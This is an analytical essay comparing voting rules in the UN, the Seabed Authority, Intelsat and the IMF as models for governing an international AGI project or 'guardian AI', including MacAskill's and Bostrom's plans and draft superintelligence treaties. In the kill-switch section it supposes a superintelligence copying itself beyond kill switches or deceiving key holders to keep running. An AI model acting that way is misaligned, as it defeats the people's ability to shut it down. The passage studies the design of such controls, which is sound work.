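Article 18 of the United Nations Charter gives each member one vote and requires two thirds of the members present and voting for "important questions". These include recommendations on peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, elections to the Security Council, and the budget. Other decisions, including whether to add a category to the two-thirds list, need a simple majority.

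A simple majority can therefore raise the threshold for its opponents. From 1961 the United States and its allies had the Assembly treat any proposal to give China's seat to the People's Republic as an important question. In October 1971 the Assembly rejected their motion to do so again by 59 votes to 55, then gave the seat to the People's Republic by 76 to 35.

Abstentions don't count as votes in the Assembly, as on the IAEA Board. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The 93 were fewer than half of the UN's members but well over two thirds of those voting.

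Most Assembly resolutions, including those adopted under the Uniting for Peace procedure, are only recommendations, which probably explains why the great powers tolerated equal votes. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness* suggests that the leading powers of 1945 wanted a UN that would not challenge their national prerogatives.

The main exception is money. The Assembly decides how much each member must pay, and a member that falls two full years behind loses its vote. Both superpowers resisted being bound in this way, and each time the Assembly gave way at least in part. By 1964 the Soviet Union had reached the two-year limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping operations it opposed. The other members avoided a confrontation by holding almost the whole session without voting, and in 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce the rule. Twenty years later the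 US Congress moved to cut the American contribution until members' votes on the budget were proportional to what they paid. The Assembly kept equal votes but agreed in December 1986 to seek consensus on the budget, which gave the largest payers much of the influence they wanted.

### How few people could carry a vote

The table below starts from the UN's smallest members and adds states until they reach the required number. It uses the UN's population projections for 2025 and assumes that all 193 members vote yes or no.

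| Aim | States needed | Their combined population | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass by simple majority | 97 | 283 million | 3.4% |
| Pass by two thirds | 129 | 719 million | 8.7% |
| Block a two-thirds vote | 65 | 78 million | 0.9% |

Tuvalu has about 9,500 people and India about 1.46 billion, so a Tuvaluan has roughly 154,000 times the voting weight of an Indian. Abstentions could lower the shares in the table further.

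The 97 smallest states are very unlikely to vote together on anything contentious, since they include states as opposed as Israel and Libya, or Norway and Belarus. A blocking minority is more plausible, because the 54 African members need only 11 allies to stop any proposal that requires a two-thirds majority.

Power to act is an even poorer guide to how often the Assembly passes resolutions than it is for the Security Council. Fewer than two in a million possible combinations of votes would reach a two-thirds majority, yet the Assembly adopts hundreds of resolutions a year.

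### The objection about small states

Forethought rejects equal votes for an international AGI project because they would give small countries power in a way that "seems arbitrary and very non-democratic". It estimates that around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. That count looks too high, because on the same UN projections a little over 60 UN members have fewer than 3.5 million people, a hundredth of the American population. The count reaches about 100 only if it includes dependent territories such as Greenland and Guam, which have no vote at the UN.

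The smaller number hardly weakens the argument, but defenders of equal votes can reasonably reply that the votes belong to states and exist partly to protect weak ones, so it is no surprise that they measure popular opinion poorly. Weighted votes can also leave a small member with no influence. When six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1958, a qualified majority on a Commission proposal needed 12 of 17 votes. Luxembourg had one vote and every other member had two or four. Luxembourg could have decided the outcome only if the other members' votes in favor had totaled exactly 11, which was impossible because their total was always even.

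Defenders can rightly point out that small states disagree with each other as much as large ones do, but this makes them attractive to a government trying to buy votes. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held an elected Council seat. A vote on a guardian AI would be worth much more than a vote on a peacekeeping mandate. Many governments have yearly budgets smaller than the cost of one large AI data centre. Under a two-thirds rule, a country trying to escape an authorisation would need to persuade only 65 governments.

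The objection is therefore strongest against making equal votes the only rule for ordering a guardian AI to act, and much weaker against giving small states a collective right to refuse.

### The Seabed Authority and its chambers

The Seabed Authority combines equal votes with such a right of refusal. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed outside national jurisdiction the common heritage of humankind, and the Authority has controlled mining there since 1994. Every party to the convention is automatically a member, and the Authority has more than 170 members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). It is a closer precedent for a guardian AI than most, because it governs one dangerous or contested activity in a place no state can claim.

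In the Assembly, each member has one vote and questions of substance need a two-thirds majority. Small states do not always use their votes. Only 85 members sent delegates to the Assembly in July 2026, and 49 members were at least two years behind on their payments.

The Authority's Assembly has less power than the one-state, one-vote rule suggests. Under the agreement the United Nations adopted in July 1994, it can decide financial matters, and any other matter the smaller Council also handles, only on the Council's recommendation. If it rejects a recommendation, it must send the matter back to the Council and cannot substitute its own version.

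The Assembly elects the Council's 36 members in five groups:

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals |
| Investors | 4 | Drawn from the eight largest investors in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Large exporters from mines on land, at least two of them developing countries |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing countries that are, for example, populous, landlocked or islands |
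| Regional balance | 18 | States from every region |

The consumers, investors and exporters each form a voting chamber. The developing countries in the last two groups form a fourth, while developed countries elected for regional balance belong to no chamber. If consensus fails, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 members support. UNCLOS Debate, a website about the convention, describes this as a veto for each chamber, though no single state has one. A chamber split two to two does not block a proposal.

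If every combination of votes were equally likely, a proposal would pass the Authority's Council in 2.5% of them, compared with 2.6% for the Security Council. The two-thirds threshold is the main reason the figure is so low, since it would still be only 3.3% without the chambers. Unlike in the Security Council, no single government can block a proposal.

Mining plans follow a different default. A Legal and Technical Commission, which now has 41 members and can vote by simple majority, recommends whether to approve a company's plan. A recommended plan passes unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. It also passes if the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days. Two investor states could block a rejection that the other 34 members wanted, and the plan passes in more than 99% of the possible combinations of votes. The 1994 negotiators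 wanted to protect miners from political obstruction, but they also moved most of the decision from the Council to the Commission. A guardian AI's governing body would likewise hand most of the decision on authorisations to a technical committee if it let the committee's recommendations stand unless every chamber objected.

### Why the United States stayed out

President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982. He objected that its decision-making would not fairly reflect American interests, and that later amendments could bind the United States without its consent. He also disliked rules that would force companies to share their mining technology. Any government asked to accept a guardian AI could make the same objection to amendments if other governments could rewrite the AI's mandate.

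The 1994 agreement addressed most of this. It created the chambers, left technology transfer to market terms, and cancelled the provisions under which a review conference could have imposed amendments. It also reserved a consumer seat for the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect. That was the United States, and the seat remains available to it even if China's economy becomes larger.

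Opposition in the Senate seems to have kept the United States out of the Authority. Forethought's overview instead suggests that the Authority failed to win over the United States because it would not adopt weighted voting. President Clinton's government was satisfied with the voting concessions it had negotiated and signed the 1994 agreement, and the Bush and Obama administrations also asked the Senate to approve the convention. Approval requires two thirds of the Senate, and by 2012, 34 senators had declared their opposition, just enough to block it. They objected mainly to a loss of sovereignty and to paying an international body a share of mining and oil revenues.

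### American mining applications in 2025 and 2026

A 1980 US law lets the government license American citizens to mine the international seabed. The Authority's own rules for commercial mining need consensus in the Council. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish them. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline and was still negotiating in July 2026.

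In March 2025 that company's Canadian parent, The Metals Company, announced that its American subsidiary would apply under the American law instead. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. In April President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for mining in national and international waters, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) recounts.

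The American regulator is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). According to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026), the company wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific and explore another 122,000. NOAA certified the exploration application in May 2026, and conservation groups sued to challenge it in September (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that a decision on the mining application was due by mid-December. If NOAA certifies it, an environmental review and a final ruling would still follow. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. In November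 2026 the United States also leased areas in its own waters off American Samoa (Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026)).

The Authority's members have agreed on little in response. In July 2026 they unanimously reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in the area, and many complained that the American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Authority's own mining arm. Yet the Council extended the exploration contract of the Nauru-sponsored company, though several members insisted that this did not prejudge an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) called the extension a reward. The American observer said that the United States had so far only announced that it had received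 applications, although NOAA had already certified one.

The Authority's voting rule matters very little to the United States, because the United States never joined and the Authority cannot stop non-members. A body that commanded a guardian AI could stop non-members, so a government in the American position would have to fight over the voting rule before the system existed.

### Bodies where equal votes do bind

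The General Assembly and the Seabed Authority suggest that powerful states accept equal votes if the decisions do not bind them or if the states most affected can block those decisions. Several organisations appear to be counterexamples.

The World Health Organization gives each member one vote. Forethought lists amendments, the budget, the choice of Director-General and the suspension of members among the questions that need a two-thirds majority. Once two thirds of the members accept an amendment to the constitution, it binds even the states that voted against it. The organisation's health regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the latest changes to those regulations in July 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

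Members of the International Whaling Commission can similarly refuse to be bound by a vote. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7 to stop commercial whaling. Norway objected, was not bound, and still hunts whales. Japan dropped its objection under American pressure and left the commission in 2019. Forethought similarly argues that Western powers accepted equal votes in the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and leaving was easy.

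The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons fits the pattern less well. Its members have equal votes and no vetoes, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia lost this important security vote and remained a member. But the organisation can only investigate, report and suspend rights, much like the IAEA.

The most demanding example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Two thirds of the parties voting can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all parties, with no right to object. However, the two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones, so either group can block a change, as the Seabed Council's chambers can. In practice, the parties have always decided by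 consensus.

States also accept binding majority votes if they can opt out or leave, so the pattern needs amending. A guardian AI's governing body could offer neither option, since its prohibitions would still cover states that left and would fail if states could opt out. It would therefore need some way for states to block decisions, and the Seabed Authority's way is milder than a veto. The United States, which had insisted on a veto in the Security Council, signed an agreement in 1994 under which it would need two other consumer states to block a decision. Those decisions concerned nickel and cobalt, though, and the United States might demand a stronger blocking power over decisions that could shut down its own laboratories.

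Founders who copied the chambers would also have to decide which states belong in each one. The Seabed Authority's Assembly draws up the lists of states that qualify for the first four groups, using measures such as mineral imports and investment. For AI the measures might be chip production or computing power, and both change quickly. If the larger assembly drew up those lists by majority vote, it could change which states were able to block its decisions.

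## Votes in proportion to money in Intelsat and the "Intelsat for AGI" plan

Governments that pay for an organisation often want votes in proportion to what they pay. Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, worked this way from 1964. It is a useful precedent for a guardian AI because the United States led the technology and could have built the network alone, but chose to take partners. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought proposed an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat, in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

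### Why Washington took partners

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the network appealed because it offered a quick victory, as America already led in communications satellites. It would also carry American influence into developing countries that might otherwise turn to the Soviet Union.

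The government also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building the system it was planning. AT&T's satellites would have needed expensive ground stations and served mainly the profitable traffic between America and Europe. The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and need only simple ground stations. In 1962 Congress set up Comsat, a private company, to build a global system with other countries. The President chose three of its fifteen directors.

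No ally had pressed for a share, and the United States committed itself before consulting any of them, though it needed foreign governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, realised they could not build one, and bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It kept the talks away from the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes. The members signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

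### The American vote plus 12.5%

Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which was based on its international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 61% of the votes. Forethought gives 60.1%, but that is inconsistent with the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% it also reports. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, which would leave the United States with 83% of its original share, and 83% of 60.1% is less than half.

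The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the voting rules. The governing committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast settled most matters, so the United States could decide these alone. It still needed other members to attend, because a meeting required members with at least 8.5 points in addition to the largest member's votes.

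Decisions on fourteen listed matters had a higher threshold, the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 points. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, the terms for new members and recommendations to amend the rules.

At the start, a decision on the list needed 73.5 votes out of 100. The United States had 61, so nothing on the list could pass without it, but it also needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 together, so at least four had to come from Europe. Europe's 30.5 votes were enough to block a decision on the list if its governments voted together.

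For decisions on the satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches in the first phases of the network, the 12.5 points the Americans needed from other members fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay a launch for two months but could not stop it if those three sided with the Americans. A body governing a guardian AI could also use a strict voting rule that relaxes after a delay, though in an emergency the delay would have to be hours.

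The allies' protection weakened as Intelsat grew. Each original member's share shrank in proportion as newcomers joined, but the United States still needed only 12.5 extra votes for a listed decision. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 12.5%, so the United States no longer needed any European vote. With newcomers at their 17% limit, the United States would have had 50.6%, and a listed decision would have needed 63.1 votes instead of 73.5. A coalition that joins a body because it would have a blocking minority should therefore check whether new members could erode it.

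Forethought reports that members took most decisions unanimously. As in the Security Council, that says little about who had influence.

### Two thirds, and a way round the largest member

The allies accepted American control in 1964 partly because the agreement was temporary. The committee had to report on a permanent arrangement by January 1969, and the members aimed to have one in force a year later. The interim agreement would stay in force until a permanent one replaced it, so the United States could keep its majority by letting the talks drag on. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

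It nevertheless ended American control. Under JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy of the voting article that Japan's space agency publishes, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. Any excess went to the other governors in equal parts. A substantive decision could pass in two ways:

1. At least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it.
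2. All the governors except at most three supported it, whatever their share of the votes.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first way alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. The rule gave the largest payer a strong position without a veto. It also stopped two or three rich members from running the organisation, because they needed a fourth.

The 1973 agreement also had a rule for disputes over which votes are procedural, a problem the Security Council faces. The board's chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule him.

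According to Forethought, the American negotiators of 1964 expected their lead in satellites to shrink, so they gave up later influence in exchange for control of the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. A government whose lead in AI was growing might refuse that trade, or it might sign the interim agreement and then have no need to sign a second one. Under Intelsat's default, the interim directors of a guardian AI would stay in charge until they agreed to leave.

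### The IMF's 85% threshold

A member can have a veto with far less than half the votes. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mainly on its quota. A formula based on the size and openness of the member's economy helps to set that quota. Changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes, as amendments do. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and Japan, with the next largest share, has about 6%, so only the United States can block a change alone.

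The American veto in the IMF depends on the voting threshold as much as on the American share of votes. As that share fell towards 20% in the 1970s, members preserved the veto by raising the requirement for amendments from 80% to 85%. In December 2010 they agreed to give emerging economies larger quotas, but the change could not take effect until the US Congress approved it, which it did in December 2015.

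Weighted voting does not necessarily let the largest member decide. Forethought also describes ITER, the project to build an experimental fusion reactor, in which Europe has 45.6% of the votes and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have 9.1% each. Members must agree unanimously on the budget, new members, amendments and the choice of director. China, Russia and the United States each accepted a fifth of Europe's votes but kept a veto over the most important questions.

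### MacAskill's plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's plan and a draft treaty in plain English. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train AI systems with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval. The project would aim for a large enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous points without a competitor overtaking it.

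Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips but would not be a founder, because China would be more likely to join without it. China and other countries could join later as ordinary members.

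Members would vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their shares in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country in good standing is one that has not trained large systems without permission or attacked members. It would also get access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries would lose access to all AI-related trade.

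Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, but major decisions would need two thirds. According to the draft treaty, major decisions include which company develops the AGI, limits on what the AI's constitution may say, when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), enforcement, and amendments to the treaty.

For a guardian AI, changing the constitution would be a mandate decision. The vote on whether a country is in good standing, also on the list, would be close to an authorisation, because a government that trained a large system without permission would lose the promise that protected its sovereignty, and members could then use their AI against it. Stopping or pausing the project's own AI is not on the list, so it would presumably take a simple majority.

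Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) bases the plan on the idea that other countries can get most of the benefits of an international project if they influence a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

### What 52% can do

With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision even if every other member opposed it, and could block any decision of either kind. The United States alone could therefore vote to stop the AI, and the other members could not do so without its support.

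If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach the two-thirds majority required for major decisions. The other eight founders would hold 15, giving the nine 67% together. The 33% on sale to the rest of the world is a third of a point short of a blocking minority, so even if China bought all of it, China could not stop the nine from changing the AI's constitution.

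However, companies and individuals who buy equity get profits but no votes. If they bought the entire 23% and their shares were left out of the vote total, that total would fall to 77. The United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass major decisions alone. It would reach two thirds once these buyers held 22 of the 23 percentage points.

The same thing could happen even if no company took part. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so other countries might not have bought any by its first day. If the project did not count unsold equity, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes and could make the early major decisions, including the choice of company and the first constitution, before anyone could outvote it.

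It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty lists a share of the profits as a benefit for non-members but mentions influence over decisions only for members. The table gives the results for each reading:

| Who owns the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | Votes that exist | US share | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
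| Other countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Other countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

To guard against this, the summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would need the agreement of five of the other eight, however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision. Four of the smaller founders might have less than 6% of the equity between them.

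The draft treaty leaves this condition out and requires only two thirds of the votes. That might be an oversight in a document its author calls rough, but it changes the plan substantially. Without the condition, the eight partners could not block a major decision with their 15%, even if they all opposed it. In the cases where the United States has more than two thirds of the votes, leaving the condition out would also let it amend the treaty by itself and remove any remaining limits on its power.

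The treaty could easily close the gap by including the founders' condition and counting non-voting equity in the total, so that the United States never exceeded 52%. It could also copy the 1973 Intelsat agreement, which let nearly all the governors together override the largest. MacAskill's plan borrows much more from the Intelsat of 1964 than from the 1973 agreement.

### Divided weights and shared kill switches

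Voting rules work only if members cannot ignore them. MacAskill worries that the United States might wait until the project had built AGI and then seize the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. He proposes two technical measures to make this harder, but the draft treaty includes neither.

The first is to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. He suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. It works like this:

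1. A computer picks a secret number that serves as the key to the encrypted weights.
2. It draws a random curve of a type that any six points determine completely, and that passes through the key at zero.
3. It gives each of the nine founders a different point on the curve.
4. Six founders can combine their points to work out the curve and read off the key. Five founders learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their five points.

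The method is mathematically sound, but whoever controls the computer that generates the key may keep a copy. The weights also have to be readable while the model is running, so a government with physical control of the data centre might copy them then. The founders would consent once and could not withdraw their consent.

The second device is a set of kill switches in the data centres, to which the leaders of all the founders would have access, even after the model was running. But if any one leader could use them alone, New Zealand could shut down the world's only AGI project. MacAskill admits that the United States would plausibly refuse this arrangement. As a milder version, he suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

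*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more precise version, in which several countries each hold a key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres. The data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. If six of nine countries had to act together to stop them, they would run as long as at least four kept sending messages. This reverses the default in the same way as the snapback on Iran, since a country that wants to object only has to stay silent and no one has to pass a stop order.

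For a guardian AI, both devices would have to work against the AI as well as against the members. A superintelligence that wanted to keep running might copy itself to computers without a kill switch, or deceive the people holding the keys. If the AI was trustworthy but its host was not, the host might use it to find and remove the switches, so the other founders would have to notice the theft and act first. The switches would be most useful early on, while the project still depended on a few large buildings that everyone could watch.

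### The case for the plan and the objections

MacAskill defends the plan by comparing it with the alternatives he considers realistic. The United States has the leading AI companies, so if other governments do nothing, it will probably dominate AGI alone, either through those companies or through a national project. A 15% share with a say on major decisions would be more than those governments would otherwise get. The United States would share the cost, gain foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips.

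He thinks a small group could also reach agreement quickly, as it did in 1964. The allies have more leverage now because American AI, unlike American satellites then, depends on foreign technology, including chips made in Taiwan and Dutch chipmaking machines. Allied governments could threaten to withhold such supplies, close their markets to American AI or build their own system, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought concedes that this leverage could slow the talks, since governments may hold out for better terms.

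The last argument is that a coalition would be harder to turn into a dictatorship than a single country, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. This matters most if the first AGI project could become a de facto world government.

The plan would also exclude most of humanity. The nine founders would hold 67% of the equity but have about 770 million people, or 9% of the world's population, on the UN's projections for 2025. India, with nearly twice as many people as the founders combined, would receive between 0.9% and 1% of the equity from the reserved 10%, depending on whether the founders also get a share of that 10%. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board. Small investors in Intelsat could pool their shares to send a joint representative, but the plan does not provide for this.

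MacAskill does not dispute this. He calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he isn't happy about it. He argues that the United States would not accept a smaller role and that some international control is better than none. He also offers other countries profits, access to AI and assurances about their sovereignty. The assurances are the weakest part of his answer because the countries receiving them could not enforce them by voting. A government with nuclear weapons might prefer to threaten the project rather than rely on them.

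The second objection is that nobody can bind a member with a majority of the votes, half of the computers and the strongest army. MacAskill answers by pointing to the technical devices. Forethought, in its study of Intelsat, asks whether anyone could enforce commitments after one member gained a decisive advantage, and leaves the question open. I do not think the voting rule can solve this problem. If two thirds of the founders refused to let the United States use the AGI for something, it might have to choose between obeying them and using force. In 1973 the United States had little reason to fight for control of Intelsat, since the dispute was about telephone satellites.

 

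MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan. He now thinks that AI improving AI may speed up progress less than he expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for concentrating development in one project. He also worries about slow decisions, bureaucracy and the concentration of power. The American government has told the Security Council that it rejects any global scheme of control. He would reply that governments will behave differently once they believe AGI is close, which is possible but untested.

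### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's alternative, Open Global Investment, has no treaty organisation. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The fullest version has a single American company, in which foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could invest up to perhaps 20% per country. Shareholders would influence the company as they do now, mainly by electing its directors. Bostrom considers the present situation a partial version of the model.

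Votes would be tied to shares, but some shares would carry more votes than others. Bostrom imagines three classes of share with one, ten and a thousand votes each, numbers he gives only as an illustration. If one share in a thousand carried a thousand votes and the rest carried one each, the holders of that 0.1% would have just over half the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but a company's founders would have a strong incentive to keep the shares with the most votes for themselves.

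He defends the model's fairness using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned by the United States would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal say, because 95.8% of humanity would have none. By this measure, a company open to investors is slightly fairer than a national project.

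MacAskill's plan does better still on the same measure. Assuming everyone had an equal say within each of three groups (Americans, citizens of the other founders and the rest of the world), its votes would have a coefficient of about 0.6 if other countries bought the 23%, and about 0.8 if companies did. Assuming an equal say is generous to the plan, since richer countries would buy most of the equity, but Bostrom makes a similar assumption about Americans.

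He prefers his model to an Intelsat for AGI because company law already exists, so nobody would have to negotiate a treaty, and because private investors could provide the money. Rich and influential Americans who owned shares would also resist a government that tried to seize the company. He concedes that other countries might find an organisation of governments more legitimate, and that they would not want the United States to tax their profits.

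The reference entry *Open Global Investment* collects the main criticisms. One is that governments cannot credibly promise to leave such a company alone. Bostrom answers that investors still trust American financial commitments. Another criticism, from the researcher Wei Dai, is that the model would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that it would be wrong to punish people financially for following the existing rules, although higher taxes would be compatible with his model.

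A more basic problem with using this model to direct a guardian AI is that votes would be for sale. A government that expected the AI to shut down one of its laboratories could buy shares before the next election of directors, and could use private investors to get around the 20% limit. Under MacAskill's plan, private buyers could not vote.

The American government would also have a veto, even if it owned no shares, because the company would be subject to American law. It could forbid the company to deploy a system, and under the Defense Production Act it can already make companies give its orders priority. Foreign shareholders might therefore outvote American ones and still be unable to make the guardian AI act. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes people will then have better advice on what should replace it.

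## Two draft treaties on superintelligence, one with majority votes and one with vetoes

Intelsat for AGI and Open Global Investment are plans for building very powerful AI. Two draft treaties linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would instead forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. Under both, human inspectors rather than a guardian AI would monitor compliance, and governments would enforce the ban. The drafts are relevant because they specify how a council would vote on projects that might lead to superintelligence, and a guardian AI's governing body would have to vote on such projects too. One draft has the council decide by majority, and the other gives each member a veto.

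The majority draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its annotations describe it as an illustrative example by people who are not policymakers and don't know international law well. The consensus draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025. They also offer their draft as an illustration, and they concede that governments are not yet willing to adopt it.

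### What the councils would control

Both drafts limit the computing used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a little less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it first. Smaller runs need no permission. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a facility that inspectors monitor.

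These limits would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years an unchanged cap would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the cap was set. Both drafts also ban research into better training methods, which should slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue. If a council cannot agree to lower the cap, the cap will therefore gradually allow more capable models.

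### Majority votes in a council of fifteen

Article III of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Each member country has one vote in the agency's conference, which sets policy and the budget. The conference also elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council for two-year terms. The other five seats belong to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Executive Council's makeup closely resembles the Security Council's, but no member has a veto.

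Most decisions need a simple majority. If every member votes, eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site that the host country must allow within 24 hours. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General, who heads the agency, takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. So does exempting safe uses such as medical AI from the training limits.

Eight members could therefore send inspectors to an American or Chinese laboratory over its government's objection. If they then found a violation, they could order the country to give up AI hardware, which is far more than the IAEA Board can demand. The inspected country's only remaining protection would be the right to reject individual inspectors.

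The council needs a quorum of ten to decide anything, so six members could block a decision by staying away, whereas it takes eight to defeat a proposal by voting against it. The permanent five would need only one other member to join them in staying away. Low participation can also make a proposal easier to pass. The council approves changes proposed by the agency's staff by a majority of those present and voting, so if ten members attend and four abstain, four votes are enough.

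Forethought describes how the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries moved from unanimity to majority voting because unanimity was impractical. States gave up their vetoes because the unions had narrow powers, and the experts who staffed them accepted losing a vote more readily than diplomats did. Setting a FLOP threshold is also technical work, but the threshold would decide whether a country could keep developing its most valuable technology, so governments would probably send diplomats.

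### A veto each for the United States and China

In the consensus draft, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. Other powerful countries could join later, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the two as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the whole council. The draft has no conference in which every party votes. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, tracks chips, monitors training and proposes rule changes.

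Each council member can veto two kinds of decisions. The council's own decisions, such as approving an inspection or adopting a budget, need consensus. The technical body's decisions stand unless a council member vetoes them. So if Washington does not respond, the technical body's exemption of a medical AI from the limits stands, but an inspection in Brazil that needs the council's approval does not go ahead.

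Challenge inspections need the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each refuse an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the country requesting the inspection nor the country facing it may vote. If the same rule applied to a council of only the United States and China, neither could vote to stop an American request to inspect a Chinese site.

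The two drafts also differ over training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In the majority draft, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency extends the deadline. In the consensus draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, so a French company, for example, would need permission from both governments.

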